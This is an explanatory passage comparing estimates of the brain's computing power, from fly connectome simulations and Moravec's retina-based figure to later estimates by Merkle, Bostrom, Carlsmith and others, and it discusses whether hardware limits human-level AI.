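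The model runs several times slower than real time in ordinary simulation software. Wang and colleagues fitted it onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which are designed for spiking networks. The main difficulty was the irregular wiring, since a few neurons have around 10,000 connections and most have far fewer. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) then ran the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connected pairs, on one low-cost reprogrammable chip. It simulated 100 milliseconds of activity in 87 milliseconds on average, although very bright visual input could make it slightly slower than real time.

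Ye's machine is slow by the chart's measure, interconnects per second. It processes a connection only when a spike arrives, and its clock rate allows at most 140 million arrivals a second. That is about a seventh of the speed the study gave for a fly, and close to what Lincoln Laboratory projected for the MX-1/16. Counting connected pairs instead of synapses lowers the figure. The machine also updates every neuron 10,000 times a second, which makes nearly 1.7 billion updates a second. These updates are probably most of its arithmetic, but the chart's measure doesn't count them.

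Eon Systems, a company whose team includes Shiu, joined his brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust from its antennae and then eating. According to Carboncopies, a foundation concerned with brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that some neuroscientists accused the company of gross misrepresentation.

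Eon's own account is far more modest than the publicity. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The brain model only signaled when to turn or speed up, through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain. The team set by hand how strongly those neurons affected the body. The model had no nerve cord, and what the simulated fly saw had little effect on what it did.

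In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that a realistic walk proves little. They connected the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body and fed signals from the body into the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial network to turn the worm's output into leg movements. The simulated fly walked much like a real one, although worms have no legs. They argue that a randomly wired network would have done just as well in place of the worm's, because all the learning took place in the artificial network.

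The same doubt applies to any model trained to walk. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) used a network wired like a fly's whole brain to control a simulated body, but the walking alone can't show that the fly's wiring was responsible. The sugar test is better evidence because Shiu and colleagues set the model's weights from the fly's own synapses instead of training them to produce the right behaviour, so its predictions about feeding could have been wrong.

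## How does the human figure compare with Moravec's and later estimates?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put the human brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second, a hundredth of the DARPA study's 10¹⁶. He started from a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer program could already do, not from a count of connections. He worked out how much computing the program needed and scaled the result up to the whole brain.

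### From the retina to the brain

The tissue was the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998) explained in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that about a million fibres leave it through the optic nerve, each signalling edges or movement in its own patch of the image. The retina processes about ten of these million-point images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point.

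1 million points × 10 images per second = 10 million detections per second

10 million detections × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second)

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Moravec's figure of 100,000 for the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's is the weakest number in the calculation. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is at least 30,000 times as large, so 100,000 is possible. But a whole human retina covers about 11 square centimetres and is about a quarter of a millimetre thick. That reduces the ratio to about 5,500 and the estimate for the brain to about 5 × 10¹² instructions per second. However, 1,000 MIPS may be too low for the retina, because it does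 more than find edges and movement, such as adjusting to brightness and comparing colours. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec called the scaling "a risky extrapolation".

Moravec raised his estimate twice, according to his paper *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). His first estimate, which he wrote up in 1974, was about 10¹² operations per second and came from comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. For his book *Mind Children* (1988), he scaled up an estimate for the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

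The neuron counts used to explain the middle figure, 10¹³, would give 10¹² instead. Moravec put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. He needed a ratio of 10,000 to reach 10¹³, so he may have used a higher neuron count for the brain in 1988.

Moravec also checked his human figure against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's specialised chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a human. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction. If his human figure had been ten times higher, a fraction of one three-hundredth would have sounded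 about as plausible.

### Moravec's chart

Moravec drew a chart much like the DARPA study's, with power (in MIPS) and memory (in megabytes) on logarithmic axes, but he put animals and machines in the same picture. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he explained that he rated each animal or machine by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. An animal's position therefore depends on what it does, whereas in the DARPA chart it depends on the animal's connections.

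A general-purpose computer of 100 million MIPS could, with the right program, imitate a human or anything else with that much computing power. The reverse isn't true, because people doing arithmetic by hand manage less than a millionth of a MIPS.

Moravec's figures are closer to the DARPA study's for flies than for people. He gave a housefly 100,000 neurons and the mental power of a 100-MIPS robot. That is 10⁸ instructions per second, a tenth of the 10⁹ that the study gave its fly. His figures give a human a million times the power of a fly, compared with ten million times in the study. However, he was inconsistent about insects and elsewhere described both 1 MIPS and 10 MIPS as insect-like.

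*Mind Children* came out the same year as the first edition of the DARPA study. Moravec's 2004 history of his own estimates doesn't mention the study.

### Why the two figures differ a hundredfold

Moravec and the DARPA study used the same figure for the brain's storage, 10¹⁴ synapses. Moravec assumed one byte per synapse, or 100 million megabytes in total.

| | DARPA study | Moravec (1998) |
|---|---|---|
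| Storage | 10¹⁴ interconnects | 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Speed | 10¹⁶ interconnects per second | 10¹⁴ instructions per second |
| Speed divided by storage | 100 per second | 1 per second |
| Work per neuron per second | 100,000 multiply-accumulates | 1,000 instructions |

The difference comes entirely from the update rate in the third row. Moravec's figures come to one megabyte per MIPS, and a computer with that ratio takes about a second to run through its memory once. He noted that computers had kept roughly this ratio throughout their history, and he took the brain's having the same ratio as support for his estimate. This support is weak because he chose a byte per synapse as a convenient round amount.

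Moravec estimated the computing power needed by very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, using whatever method takes the least computation. He didn't assume that a program would visit each synapse once a second, and he conceded that 1,000 instructions a second are probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

For the retina, such a program can need far less computation than the DARPA study's method implies. By that method, 100 million retinal neurons with 1,000 connections each, used 100 times a second, would need 10¹³ multiply-accumulates a second. Moravec's program needed 10⁹ instructions a second, a ten-thousandth as many. Many retinal neurons have far fewer than 1,000 connections, so the true gap is smaller. For the whole brain, the gap shrinks to a hundredfold because Moravec multiplied his retinal figure by the ratio of brain volume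 to retina volume, which he put at 100,000, rather than by the ratio of neurons, which is 1,000.

The estimates also use different units. Grace (2015) converted Moravec's 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10¹³ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), using a relationship fitted to past computers. The DARPA figure is 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which would make it almost 700 times as large.

### Later estimates

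Researchers who multiply synapses by a rate usually get a figure near 10¹⁶. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, used 10¹⁵ synapses and 10 impulses a second, which is ten times as many synapses as the DARPA study used and a tenth of its rate. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in his 1999 estimate, used the same number of synapses as the study but a rate of 200 a second instead of 100. That gives 2 × 10¹⁶, or "20 million billion calculations per second", as he put it in Edge's *The Singularity*.

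The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave each neuron 5,000 synapses, kept the rate of 100 signals per second and counted five bits per signal. This gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. Leaving out the factor of five, which measures information rather than arithmetic, gives 5 × 10¹⁶. He treated his number as an upper limit and Moravec's as the low alternative, and suggested that the brain's redundancy might explain the gap.

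These estimates agree more closely than their assumptions do. Merkle and the DARPA study differed tenfold on both the number of synapses and the firing rate, but in opposite directions, so the differences cancelled. If neurons average only about one spike a second, as estimates from the brain's energy supply suggest, all of these totals are too high.

Merkle made his own estimate from the brain's energy use. He calculated that a nerve impulse uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules to travel a millimetre, so a brain that spends 10 watts on signalling can move impulses at most 2 × 10¹⁵ millimetres a second in total. Assuming one synapse per millimetre, he got a limit of 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second, a fifth of the DARPA figure. The assumption is shaky because he based it on how many synapses a signal could cross in sequence while a person recognises an image, but a fibre can contact many synapses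 along a single millimetre.

He also scaled up from the retina, as Moravec did, and got 10¹² to 10¹⁴. His overall estimate was 10¹³ to 10¹⁶.

More recent authors have mostly chosen among existing numbers. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses his figure unchanged. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same figure and raises it to 10²⁴ operations a year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ a second, arguing that the brain is unusually efficient. It allows for a hundredfold error in either direction. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, took 10¹⁶ as the middle of a published range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. He attributed the spread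 to what people count, with the low estimates covering spikes crossing synapses and higher ones adding processing inside dendrites and slower chemical signals.

Estimates are much higher when the aim is to copy a particular brain in detail. In a 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at several levels of detail. A model of groups of neurons would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and one of individual spiking neurons 10¹⁸. (The factors they listed for spiking neurons, 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps a second, multiply to 10¹⁹.) Modelling the electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts would take 10²², and adding the cell's chemistry 10²⁵. Their appendix of earlier estimates, which doesn't include the DARPA study, goes up to 10²⁸, for a theory in which protein structures inside the cell do the computing.

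Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, proposed 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes for the human brain, about 75,000 times Moravec's storage figure. They argued that small spheres of neurons store memories as patterns of electrical activity. The simulations they described in most detail had only five or ten neurons, which is weak support for an estimate covering 86 billion neurons. They noted that their estimate is consistent with the physical limit on energy per operation, but so are many much lower estimates.

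The unit closest to the DARPA study's is traversed edges per second (TEPS), from a computer benchmark that measures how quickly a machine can follow the links of a large network. The benchmark tests communication more than arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats each spike arriving at a synapse as one traversed edge. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the brain performs between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The DARPA figure is 16 to 560 times higher, almost entirely because of its faster rate.

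| What the estimate counts | Source | Method | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events | DARPA study | 10¹⁴ synapses × 100 | 10¹⁶ |
| Synaptic events | Merkle | 10¹⁵ synapses × 10 | 10¹⁶ |
| Synaptic events | Merkle | Energy used by nerve impulses | At most 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Synaptic events | Bostrom | 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 100 × 5 bits | 10¹⁷ |
| Synaptic events | Kurzweil | 10¹⁴ synapses × 200 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
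| Synaptic events | Sharma | Middle of a published range | 10¹⁶ |
| Equivalent function | Moravec, 1988 | Retina × 10,000 | 10¹³ |
| Equivalent function | Moravec, 1998 | Retina × 100,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Equivalent function | Merkle | Retina × 100 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Equivalent function | Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy | Four methods compared | 10¹⁵ |
| Equivalent function | *GATE* | Carlsmith's figure, raised | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
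| Detailed emulation | Sandberg and Bostrom for the Future of Humanity Institute | Spiking neurons; electrical detail; chemistry | 10¹⁸; 10²²; 10²⁵ |
| Detailed emulation | Ma and Guo | Simulated spheres of neurons | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Communication | AI Impacts | Synapses × average firing rate | 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ |

### Is hardware the obstacle?

A computer that matches any of these numbers still needs a program. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence and Moravec's adviser, argued in the 1970s that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Merkle called software "a major challenge", and Kurzweil said people disagreed more about whether the software would exist than about whether the hardware would.

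Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in May 2008. Although that speed was about ten times Moravec's figure and equal to Carlsmith's, nobody knew how to make the machine think like a person.

The usual reply is that these figures help estimate when hardware will no longer hold back human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* argues that, given how much people disagree about the importance of hardware, human-level AI is disproportionately likely to arrive around when human-level hardware does. It could still arrive earlier or later, because a program more efficient than the brain could run on less powerful hardware, and a less efficient one would need more.

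Some historical evidence supports Moravec. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but most AI researchers were still working with about 1 MIPS because they had moved to ever cheaper machines. Programs that could read most printed text appeared when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and trainable ones followed at 100 MIPS. Methods and data also improved in those years, so the timing doesn't show how much of the progress came from faster computers.

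Some problems that looked like failures of method did turn out to be partly due to a lack of computing power. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, worked for up to a few thousand neurons but didn't scale well. Engineers now use it to train networks with 10¹¹ to 10¹² weights, the range that *Hostages* (2026) gives for the largest current networks.

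An estimate of how fast a brain runs is least useful for predicting training, because it doesn't show how much experience a machine will need. *GATE* cites an estimate of about 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A brain working at the DARPA study's rate would use its connections that many times in about 32 years. But large language models learn from far more text than people do. *Hostages* puts their training text at around 10¹³ words or word fragments, and the words a person encounters by adulthood at 10⁸ to 10⁹.

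### Moravec's forecast for the 2020s

In 1998 Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, before 2030, and he had a price of about $1,000 in mind. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars. It performs about 10¹⁴ floating-point operations a second, so it meets his speed target if one such operation counts as an instruction.

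Moravec was far off on memory. The card has 32 gigabytes, but he estimated that matching a human would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times as much. He had found a ratio of about one megabyte per MIPS in machines from the first electronic computers to the supercomputers of the 1990s, but graphics chips don't follow it. They can do so much arithmetic for their price partly because they have relatively little memory.

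Moravec's timetable for robots was much further off. In 2000 he expected that by about 2010 there might be human-sized "universal robots" with lizard-like minds of 5,000 MIPS, which their owners could program for almost any simple chore. Ordinary desktop processors far exceeded 5,000 MIPS by 2010, but nobody was selling such a robot.
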